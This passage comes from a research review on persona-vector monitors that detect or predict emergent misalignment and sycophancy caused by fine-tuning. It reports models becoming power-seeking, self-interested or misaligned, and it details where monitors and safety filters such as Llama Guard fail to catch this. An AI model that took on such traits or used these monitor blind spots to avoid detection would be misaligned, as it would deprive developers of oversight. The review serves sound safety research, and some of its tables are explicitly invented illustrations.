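Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so a rise in the reading between two checkpoints doesn't show which change caused it. Kaplan varied only the share of harmful examples. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions each time, replacing between 0% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He took readings with the published code of Nghiem and colleagues and compared each model's reading with that of the model trained only on correct answers.

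He also asked the models whether they would take opportunities to gain more resources, access or autonomy than their task required. Of the seven traits, power-seeking is the closest to this behaviour. The table gives the change in the reading and in the behaviour, each as a percentage of its change in the model trained only on harmful answers. The behaviour figures are for the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

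| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Self-interested behaviour | 11% | 35% | 71% | 84% | 100% |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two models, because the reading and the behaviour rise together over several steps. The reading does have a lower limit, since it had not moved at a harmful share of 7.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reading and the behaviour matched less closely. At a harmful share of 75%, the reading had covered 94% of its full change and the behaviour about 61%, although the behaviour figure is very uncertain.

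Small differences between readings are hard to interpret. When Kaplan repeated the fully harmful run on Qwen with another random seed, the power-seeking reading differed by 16% of the full change, and the readings for corrigibility and confidence by more than 20%. Using different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars calculated from the prompts alone would be far too narrow. The rise from 71% to 94% in the table is not much larger than the difference between two runs on the same data.

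A bigger problem is that training Qwen on correct answers alone moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful answers, yet the model did not become more self-interested. If both shifts go in the same direction, about two-thirds of the total drift from the original model is unrelated to the harmful content. Training on correct answers did do some harm, since the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. Even so, a developer who compared the fine-tuned model only with its starting model would have seen a large shift in the power-seeking reading without a matching change in behaviour.

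Kaplan concludes that the readings are sensitive but not specific, and that a developer needs a matched control to interpret them. Nghiem and colleagues also found substantial drift in harmless models in a matched experiment on extreme sports. Their calibration partly solves this problem, because the regressor learns how much drift to expect from harmless data such as school mathematics, but only for the kinds of harmless data included in the calibration.

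### Whether the alarm comes early

A monitor would be most valuable if the reading rose before the behaviour changed, because the developer could stop the run in time. Nghiem and colleagues checked this for the seven-trait monitor in the 24 test runs that became dangerous. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the first dangerous behaviour in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. On average it came 0.4 training steps early, which is negligible when checkpoints are ten steps apart.

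The amount of warning varied between models. On risky financial advice, the alarm came ten steps early on average for Llama and about three for Qwen, but it gave no warning for Mistral or Gemma. All five of the monitor's false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, before those runs first crossed the 6% limit, so they could be counted as early warnings. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but all 12 used number sequences, so this is weak evidence about other harmless data.

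The monitor is unlikely to give an early alarm because the team fitted its regressor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. A perfect version would trigger exactly when the behaviour crossed the limit. To find out whether activations change before behaviour does, researchers could fit a regressor to the misalignment rate 20 or 30 steps later. The behavioural labels are also noisy near the 6% limit, so a lead of ten steps in a single run could be luck.

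### Outside the conditions of calibration

A developer will rarely fine-tune under exactly the conditions the monitor was calibrated for. The calibration runs have to include dangerous checkpoints, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated the seven-trait monitor without any harmful advice and tested it on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. It missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints, so it did not need to be calibrated on advice of this kind. When they also removed the extreme sports data from calibration, it missed 68%.

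In Qwen and Gemma, the monitor then missed every dangerous checkpoint because its predictions could not exceed 6%, however far the readings rose. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its calibration data, so it can't predict anything higher than the highest value in that data. Without the sports data, neither model had a calibration checkpoint above 6%. Mistral had 65 dangerous checkpoints left, mostly from the harmful requests and insecure code, and its monitor missed only 1.9%.

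The team also applied the calibrated seven-trait monitor to other kinds of run. They did not repeat these tests with the evil vector.

| What changed after calibration | Missed | Flagged | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% missed, 2.6% flagged, with a lower threshold |
| A new model, Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% | 0% missed, 5.9% flagged, after recalibration |
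| A new model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% | 16.4% missed, 0% flagged, after recalibration |

The LoRA-calibrated monitor predicted misalignment rates that were too low for models trained with full fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the drift reached its final level within ten steps, whereas under LoRA it built up over about 60. The size of the drift then no longer shows how far the model has gone toward misalignment. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% caught more than half of the cases the monitor had missed, but the team picked that value by looking at the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

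**Larger models.** The monitor for the 14-billion-parameter models came from calibration runs on the four smaller models. It worked well on Microsoft's Phi-4, which is unrelated to any of them, but failed completely on the larger Qwen, even though a smaller Qwen was in the calibration set. Belonging to the same model family is evidently a poor guide to whether a monitor will transfer. The monitor failed on Qwen partly because its predictions were too low. They still ranked the checkpoints fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the predictions for dangerous checkpoints were all below 6%. A simpler ridge regressor transferred better, missing 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints.

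Harmless drift accumulates as training continues. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four original models for 626 steps, about five times as long as before, on either risky financial advice or Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. None of the models trained on Alpaca became dangerous, but an alarm based only on the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of their checkpoints.

The team then built another alarm that also used the number of training steps and the drift per step, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. This alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in all four models. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms in three of the models and flagged 2.8% of Gemma's checkpoints. Using all seven traits in the same type of alarm made it worse, and it flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

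The good result depends on setting the new alarm's threshold within a narrow range. The alarm goes off when the estimated probability of danger exceeds 50%. At 40%, it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed about a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones. The right threshold for another model or a run of a different length could easily fall outside this range.

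**Misaligned starting models.** The monitor failed most badly on runs that started from an already misaligned model. With the original calibration, it never raised an alarm at any threshold from 5% to 30%. After recalibration on such runs, it flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. The two error rates were closest at a threshold of about 22%, where it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the safe ones. These rates are very uncertain because there were only nine test runs. In this analysis, the threshold also defined which checkpoints counted as dangerous, so at 22% a model that gave misaligned answers to a fifth of the questions would count as safe.

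## Predicting the change from the training data

Drift can be measured only after training. Developers would rather know whether a dataset will make a model malicious before paying for the run, so Chen's team proposed taking a reading from the training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that Chen's team found strong correlations between these readings and later changes in behaviour. Other experiments support the method when the training answers themselves show the trait, but it works less well when the trait appears only in the trained model, as malice can after training on wrong arithmetic.

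### Data projection and its reference

A training example consists of a prompt x and an answer y. Researchers pass both through the starting model and take the reading over the answer. They then subtract the reading for a reference answer y′ to the same prompt and average over all n examples:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left[\bar{\mathbf{h}}_0(x_i,y_i)-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_0(x_i,y_i')\right]\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

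The subscript 0 means that every activation comes from the starting model, whose weights don't change. There are two common choices for y′:

- **The starting model's own answer.** P then measures how far the training answers lie, along the trait direction, from what the model would have written anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, attribute this version to Chen's team.
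- **The answer in a matched control dataset.** If the control gives true answers where the training data give false ones, P measures what the falsehood adds.

Without the model's own answers for comparison, a dataset's reading partly reflects its subject matter. Suppose the answers in a crime fiction dataset average 6 on the malice vector, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 5.5. In a recipe dataset, the training answers average 2 and the model's own average −1. The crime fiction looks more worrying because its reading is three times as high. But the recipes have a P of 3 and the crime fiction has a P of only 0.5, so training on the crime fiction would teach the model little that it doesn't already do.

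Using the model's own answers as the reference takes longer because the model has to write them. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 seconds without a reference. The model's answers may also differ from the training answers in length or format, which can affect P. A matched control avoids this problem, but someone has to write it, and a developer with a dataset of unknown quality rarely has a harmless version of it.

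Kowal and colleagues also derived the data projection from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Their derivation shows what the projection leaves out. If **g** is the change in activations that an example pushes for, its approximate effect on the reading for a test question is

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top} M\,\mathbf{g}$$

The matrix M describes how a weight change learned from the training example affects the activations on the test question. Replacing M with the identity matrix and estimating **g** from the difference between the training answer and the model's own answer gives the data projection for that example, up to scale. The method therefore assumes that what the model learns from an example carries over unchanged to other questions. Emergent misalignment breaks this assumption, because the model's behavior on other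 questions differs from what it learned from the data.

### Answers graded by how wrong they are

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested data projection on false but harmless answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They prompted the model under study to write wrong answers and then to rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. When a user asks where to see the Eiffel Tower, one level 1 answer is Madrid, and one level 5 answer is that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

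They removed the prompts that had asked for errors and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level of wrongness, and on correct answers as a control. Misalignment rose with wrongness in all four subjects. The team also gave the starting model a choice between the true answer and wrong ones, and measured the probability it gave to each. The less probability it gave to answers like those in the training data, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. Within each subject, the strength of this correlation was above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute.

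The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the true answer more probability in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

The experiment used eight persona vectors: dishonesty, overconfidence, machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), hallucination, manipulativeness, sycophancy, evil and callousness. After fine-tuning, the models had drifted most on the first three, and the drift was larger when the data was more wrong. Readings taken on the training data before any fine-tuning also rose with wrongness for these three traits. Within a subject, the median rank correlation between the dishonesty reading and the level of wrongness was 0.80, and overconfidence rose at every step in all four subjects. The data readings came from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so the match between data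 and drift is indirect.

Comparing datasets across subjects was harder. The dishonesty reading for sports stayed below zero even for the most wrong answers, so no single threshold for flagging datasets would have worked for all four subjects. Across all 20 datasets, the correlation between the data reading and later misalignment was 0.05 for dishonesty, 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism. A developer who relied on the dishonesty vector, the obvious choice for false answers, would have learned almost nothing about which datasets would lead to the most misalignment.

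The team describes these readings as plain averages, so they still include differences between subjects. Subtracting the reading for correct answers in the same subject might have helped, because it should remove much of the difference in baselines.

### One false fact taught in two ways

Few developers would train a model on nonsense, but many update what a model knows. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They started with 20 candidates and kept the 12 for which the starting model clearly represented the true version as true. For each fact, they made two false datasets:

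- **Instruction.** The prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, using a particular false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false.
- **Story.** The prompt described a world in which the same claim was true, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

One false claim was that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union and never left. The questions included whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris. Each false dataset had a control dataset written the same way but with the true fact. The team again removed the prompts before fine-tuning.

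The instruction dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For the twelfth, about mitochondria, it caused more misalignment on Betley's questions, but the two datasets tied on the second set. The gap was wide for some facts, including one about Pluto, and almost zero for others.

Results from a truthfulness probe may explain why the datasets had different effects. Most models trained on the story represented the false claim as at least as true as the real fact. Models trained on the instruction data more often stated the false claim while still representing the real fact as true. Among these models, the correlation between still representing the real fact as true and misalignment on Betley's questions was 0.96, excluding Pluto, which did not fit the pattern.

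The team then asked whether a developer could have spotted the more dangerous dataset before training. They screened the data for seven of the facts with the safety classifier Llama Guard and with GPT-4o as a judge of harm:

| Dataset | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The false-fact dataset flagged most often | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
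| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both filters flagged openly harmful text but almost none of the false facts. Llama Guard also flagged nearly half of the prudent financial advice, so it seems to respond to the topic as well as to harm.

A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts how often each word occurs, distinguished instruction answers from story answers with 89.3% accuracy. But when the team trained it on six facts and tested it on the seventh, accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It had mostly learned wording specific to each fact, which would not help a developer screen a new dataset.

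Both datasets of false facts had higher persona vector readings than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest difference on hallucination. But the two false datasets had similar readings on every trait, including evil, with overlapping confidence intervals.

A fact-by-fact comparison of the two false datasets in the paper's appendix complicates this result. The instruction data had a clearly higher sycophancy reading for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Its dishonesty reading was clearly higher for four facts and its manipulativeness reading for three. The appendix doesn't mention subtracting the true controls, so differences in how the answers were written may account for some of the gap.

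The sycophancy reading gave a consistent result across facts, unlike the bag-of-words classifier, though comparing averages is easier than classifying single answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are cautious about this result because the instruction prompt demanded compliance, so the sycophancy vector may have measured the compliant tone of the answers rather than whatever makes them dangerous. Rewriting the instruction data under a prompt that demands less compliance would help to separate the two explanations.

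### Detecting falsehood and predicting misalignment

The hallucination and dishonesty vectors gave higher readings on false answers than on true ones, as they should. The team compared these readings with how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but did not score the models for fabrication or dishonesty. The results therefore do not establish that the vectors failed to predict their own traits. If both models had become equally prone to making things up, similar hallucination readings would have been the correct prediction.

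The result is worse for the evil vector, because evil is much closer to what the misalignment questions measure. The story data caused less misalignment than the instruction data, but the evil vector's reading was no lower for the story data, and for three of the seven facts it was clearly higher.

Using the starting model's own answers as the reference would not have solved the problem. Both datasets answer the same questions, so the reference reading R would be the same for both. If A and B are the readings for the instruction data and the story data, then

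$$(A-R)-(B-R)=A-B$$

and the reference cancels out. This leaves the direct comparison from the appendix, in which the evil vector tended to point the wrong way.

In the first experiment, the starting model's disbelief in the answers predicted misalignment better, and a developer could also measure it before training. However, measuring it requires knowing the true answers. It also can't distinguish the instruction dataset from the story dataset, because both teach the same false fact and the starting model disbelieves it equally. The outcome for those datasets depends on whether the model still believes the true fact after training.

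### Testing a vector on its own trait

To test whether a sycophancy vector predicts sycophancy, researchers would need to compute the data projection for many datasets, fine-tune a model on each, and measure how much the model's trait expression score for sycophancy changes. Choosing the datasets would be the hardest part.

Datasets made entirely of trait-showing answers are a poor choice for testing a predictor because they produce models with similar levels of trait expression. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuning on such data raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. If nearly every model ends up close to 100%, we can't tell whether the predictor ranks datasets correctly. Mixing trait-showing answers into ordinary data at different rates would produce a wider range of outcomes.

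*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting the effects of fine-tuning from the training data. Its datasets are wholly harmless, wholly harmful, or ordinary training data with harmful examples added at rates of 10%, 25% or 50%. The task is to predict whether a given dataset will increase a given kind of failure in a given model, and the benchmark covers 16 kinds, including sycophancy. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the shift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. Predictors are tested on unseen models and datasets.

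The benchmark also provides baseline scores for persona vectors to beat. Among language models that estimated the risk from a sample of the data alone, the best had an AUROC of 0.653. A system that combined an AI auditor's ratings of the data with information about the model and the type of failure reached 0.801. None of the methods compared used persona vectors. The benchmark measures outcomes with multiple-choice questions, so a full test would also need to score ordinary answers.

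Kowal and colleagues come closest to such a test. They took four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were flawed. The flaws were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples in each dataset by their projection onto an evil or a sycophancy vector, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on selected examples, and had a judge score the resulting models for the same trait.

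Removing the examples with the highest projections generally weakened the trait. For evil, this worked well on opinions and medical advice, where the training answers resemble the behavior the judge scored. On mathematics mistakes, ranking by the reading without a reference sometimes failed completely, and projections with the model's own answers as the reference were less reliable than influence functions. The assumption about M should matter most here, since an arithmetic error has little in common with an evil answer. *Concept Influence*, the team's own method, still estimates how training on one example affects other questions. It did best on all four datasets but took about eight times as long as the projection with a reference.

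Simple readings also did well on more ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, a model without assistant training, on a large set of human-written conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the team trained it on only the 5% of examples that looked safest on the evil vector, the score was 0.8, with no loss in conversational ability. This filtering used no reference and beat the slower methods. But all the evil scores were so low that the experiment is only weak evidence about predicting a serious change.

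These experiments show that projections can help choose which examples to remove from a dataset. A developer choosing between two datasets needs to compare their overall effects, which depend on the amount of data as well as the average. A dataset of a thousand examples and one of a hundred thousand can have the same P, but they may not change a model equally.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, projected data from each training stage of three open models onto a sycophancy vector. In two of the models, the data for preference training, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, had about the same average projection as the data for supervised fine-tuning, but there was much more supervised fine-tuning data. Consistent with this, on every benchmark the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92% of their scores after preference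 training. Yang and colleagues call the projections suggestive, not proof of cause, and they did not retrain the models without the high-scoring data.

### Searching without a chosen trait

A persona vector can only warn about a trait that someone thought to measure. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, avoid choosing one by averaging the starting model's activations over the training data and adding this average to its activations while it answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the data may change them in the same way. They tried this on Qwen3-14B with data that looked harmless but shifted the model's preferences:

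| Share of answers naming | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also picked the best result from a range of strengths, and a developer would not know in advance which strength would predict best.

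Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search preference data for features that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Before training begins, these features suggest what a model might learn from the data, including unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy.

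Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, work in the opposite direction, starting from models that are already misaligned. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and computer security, and on harmless answers in the same subjects. They then compared how active each feature i was in the two kinds of model on the same 44 prompts:

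$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{misaligned}} - Z_i^{\text{aligned}}$$

where Z is the feature's average activation. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules had become more active, while those for refusal, empathy and being an assistant had become less active.

The team picked about 30 promising features per model and steered the harmless models with them. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But features that had changed more during fine-tuning were not more effective at causing misalignment. A large shift in a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature caused the misalignment, and the same could be true of a large drift along a persona vector.

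Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. The search found text about villains, stories of domination and coercion, and many sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' developers have not published their training data, so nobody knows whether it included these documents. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 documents that most strongly activated a feature made that feature more active for 21 of the 23 features tested.

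However, the documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. For three of the features, the researchers turned the documents into answers to matching prompts, keeping their content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. These raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. In this case, activations measured on the documents were a good guide to which features would become more active, but not to whether the model would misbehave.

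The content still mattered. Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 10.4% after training on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote from the selected documents, but 4.0% after training with the same settings on answers it wrote from random documents. It is unclear whether the synthetic answers worked better because they read like an assistant's replies or because a model wrote them. Having people write assistant-style answers on the same themes would help settle this.

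## Separating one trait from another

A model's reading on the malice vector is more useful if it stays low when the model has only become more sycophantic. Otherwise, a developer can tell that the model has changed but not what to fix. To test this, researchers need to take models trained toward several different traits and measure each one along every vector.

### A table of trained and measured traits

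The table shows drifts that two imaginary monitors might report, in standard deviations. All the numbers are invented.

| Model trained toward | A: malice | A: sycophancy | A: fabrication | B: malice | B: sycophancy | B: fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Fabrication | 0.7 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
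| Nothing harmful (matched control) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each of monitor A's readings rises mainly in the model trained toward that trait. In the malice column, the malicious model's drift is about seven times the next largest for monitor A, but only 1.1 times for monitor B. Monitor B would still pass a test that compared the malicious model only with its control, because the model's drift of 4.8 is far above the control's 0.5. It would make a good general alarm, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether a model had become malicious or sycophantic.

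A uniform rise like monitor B's can come from overlap between the vectors. If the malice and sycophancy vectors have a cosine of 0.6, a shift of 5 along the sycophancy vector raises the malice reading by 0.6 × 5 = 3, even if the model has not become more malicious. But the rise can also be correct, because training a model to flatter people might make it more manipulative. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a second table in which a judge scores every model for every trait. If the sycophantic model also scores high for malice there, its high malice reading is correct.

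Published results fill in only parts of such a table. Su and colleagues' main analysis covers only the malice reading. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closer to a full row, with readings for several traits. These rose unevenly, most for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. But without models trained toward traits such as callousness, we can't know whether the same three readings would rise most after any harmful training.

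### The common axis of drift

The best evidence for something like a uniform rise comes from Nghiem and colleagues. They measured how far the final checkpoint of each of their 48 calibration runs had drifted on seven traits. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and found that a single component explained 78.6% of the variation. If the seven measurements had varied independently and by equal amounts, each component would have explained about 14%.

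As models moved along this axis, their harmlessness and helpfulness readings fell most, with weights of 0.60 and 0.52. Honesty and corrigibility fell less, while power-seeking, confidence and sycophancy rose. A model trained on insecure code can therefore show a higher sycophancy reading without having been trained to flatter.

In Llama and Gemma, even harmless training on school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. In Mistral and Qwen, both the direction and the distance differed.

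Some of this could be an artefact of the vectors. The average size of the cosine between two trait vectors ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma, and the most closely related pair reached 0.66. A shift along one vector then changes several readings at once, which creates a common axis even if the model's traits change separately. Nghiem and colleagues checked for this in three ways:

1. **Ignoring the trait vectors.** They analysed the drift in each model's full activations, which have thousands of dimensions. The main component explained 37% to 78% of the variation, depending on the model, and the top five explained at least 96.9%. With random drifts of the same length, the main component rarely explained more than 13% to 24%.
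2. **Removing the overlap.** They converted the seven drifts into those that the nearest set of perpendicular vectors would have given. If Δ is the list of drifts and G is the matrix of cosines between the trait vectors, the converted drifts are

$$\tilde{\Delta} = G^{-1/2}\,\Delta$$

The main component still explained 67% to 98% of the variation within each model, but its share across all four models fell from 78.6% to 56.9%. In a third test, each model's drift was replaced with a random direction of the same length, and the seven readings were taken with the real vectors as before. In 95% of 1,000 attempts, the main component explained no more than 54.5% of the variation across the four models, about 24 points below the figure for the real drift.

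Overlap therefore explains only part of the common axis. The last check also shows that overlapping vectors can make random changes look like a pattern that accounts for around half of the variation. After the conversion, the share across all models was lower than the share within any one of them, which suggests that the models' axes are less similar than the 78.6% implies.

The choice of data also limits the result. Nobody trained these models toward sycophancy or any other single trait. If models were each trained toward one trait and measured on all of them, the strongest effects could still appear where the trained and measured traits match.

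Nghiem and colleagues advise treating the seven traits as a joint coordinate system "rather than disentangled behavioral probes". The smaller differences between traits still matter. Two Llama runs reached almost the same point on the common axis but drifted in visibly different ways on the seven separate traits, and only one of them produced a dangerous model.

### When a whole character moves

Readings might also rise together because fine-tuning changes which character the model plays, and a character has many traits. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become in nine misaligned fine-tunes. They then steered the original GPT-4o with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

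They called the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. In the models they examined, the change in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones.

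Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some more likely than others to give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen those characters, including their other traits. The "bad boy" character that appears in the written reasoning of some of the team's other models fits this explanation.

Malice and dishonesty readings may rise together because the model is playing someone who is both malicious and dishonest. In that case, making the vectors more distinct would not remove the rise, and it shouldn't, because the model would be showing both traits.

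However, the toxic persona alone can't account for all the results. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Obviously wrong training data tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong data tended to activate a feature for understatement. None of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched the effect of any single feature, so fine-tuning probably shifts a mixture of personas.

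### Sycophancy is more than one behaviour

Each column of the table assumes that its trait is a single thing. Sycophancy probably isn't. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated two sycophantic behaviours and compared them with ordinary agreement:

- **Sycophantic agreement.** The model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer. For instance, it agrees that 18 − 12 is 5.
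- **Sycophantic praise.** The model lavishes praise on the user, whether or not the user is right.
- **Genuine agreement.** The model repeats a user's claim, and the claim is true.

One study used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer. It varied the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently, then computed a difference of means for each behaviour.

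In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer.

Steering changed the targeted behaviour much more than the other two. In each cell below, the first number is the average change in the steered behaviour, and the second is the average of the largest change in either of the others, both in percentage points.

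| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation was less sharp in more natural conversations. In one test, a user held on to a false belief over several turns. Steering with the sycophantic agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model changed its mind (0.14 and 0.10 extra reversals), and neither affected praise.

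Sycophantic and genuine agreement can have identical wording and differ only in whether the claim is true, so the model's representation of truth may account for some of the difference between their directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. They also inserted the praise into the answers and did not test naturally occurring flattery.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) examined what happens when a single vector has to cover both kinds of agreement. Buchan told Llama 3 8B to talk like a friend in a casual conversation, then asked it separately whether it agreed with an opinion and with the opposite opinion. A model that tells cat lovers it prefers cats and dog lovers it prefers dogs is just going along with the user. Asking about only one side can be misleading. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better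 than films, but it rejected the opposite view about as often, so it seems to have a stable preference for books.

Buchan then subtracted the model's average activation when it agreed from its average when it disagreed, and added the resulting vector while the model was answering. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89% from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a starting rate of 96%. The vector mainly reduced sycophancy, but it also made the model less willing to confirm facts. With a neutral prompt, agreement with true statements fell further, from 100% to 70% at half the steering strength.

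The geometry matters more for a monitor. The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement lay in clearly different regions, but their projections onto this particular vector were almost equal. A monitor using it would therefore probably give similar readings for both kinds of agreement.

Buchan's result is compatible with the cleaner separation that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. He contrasted agreement with disagreement in general, so he got a vector for agreement in general. He also worked mainly at layer 8, and Vennemeyer's team found that the two kinds of agreement look alike in early layers. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because Buchan's vector was just as unspecific at layer 16. His results come from a single model, apart from a brief test on Mistral 7B, where steering barely worked.

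Other forms of sycophancy may also divide into separate groups. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five sycophancy datasets, some of which concern emotional validation or accepting a user's framing of a problem. The datasets fell into two clusters. A probe trained on one dataset worked well on others in its cluster but poorly on those outside it. Five deception datasets showed no such clear division.

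### What a single sycophancy vector measures

Sycophancy is usually described as including agreement, praise and validation, so a vector built from that description mixes these behaviours. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, this is also why such vectors steer well. A difference-of-means vector overlaps with each behaviour, so adding it strengthens several at once.

Mixing causes more trouble in a reading. Suppose that praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement lie along three perpendicular directions, and that the sycophancy vector is (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Four different changes would then have these effects:

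| What fine-tuning changed | Shift in activations | Drift on the sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| More praise | (6, 0, 0) | 4 |
| More agreement with false claims | (0, 6, 0) | 4 |
| More agreement with true claims | (0, 0, 6) | 2 |
| Less praise, more agreement with false claims | (−6, 6, 0) | 0 |

A developer can't tell from a drift of 4 whether the model has started to gush or to endorse dangerous mistakes. Worse, a developer who trains a model to stop gushing might see no drift even as the model begins to agree that people with high blood sugar may lower their insulin dose.

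Mixing praise and sycophantic agreement in one vector also affects tests of it. A vector dominated by praise would appear to work better on Su and colleagues' sycophantic models than on Mukherjee and colleagues' models. Separate vectors for the two would avoid this, as long as researchers also measured them on conversations in which the user is right.

### Making vectors perpendicular

One remedy for overlapping vectors is to subtract the shared part. To make the malice vector **m** perpendicular to the sycophancy vector **s**, researchers compute

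$$\mathbf{m}' = \mathbf{m} - \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{s}$$

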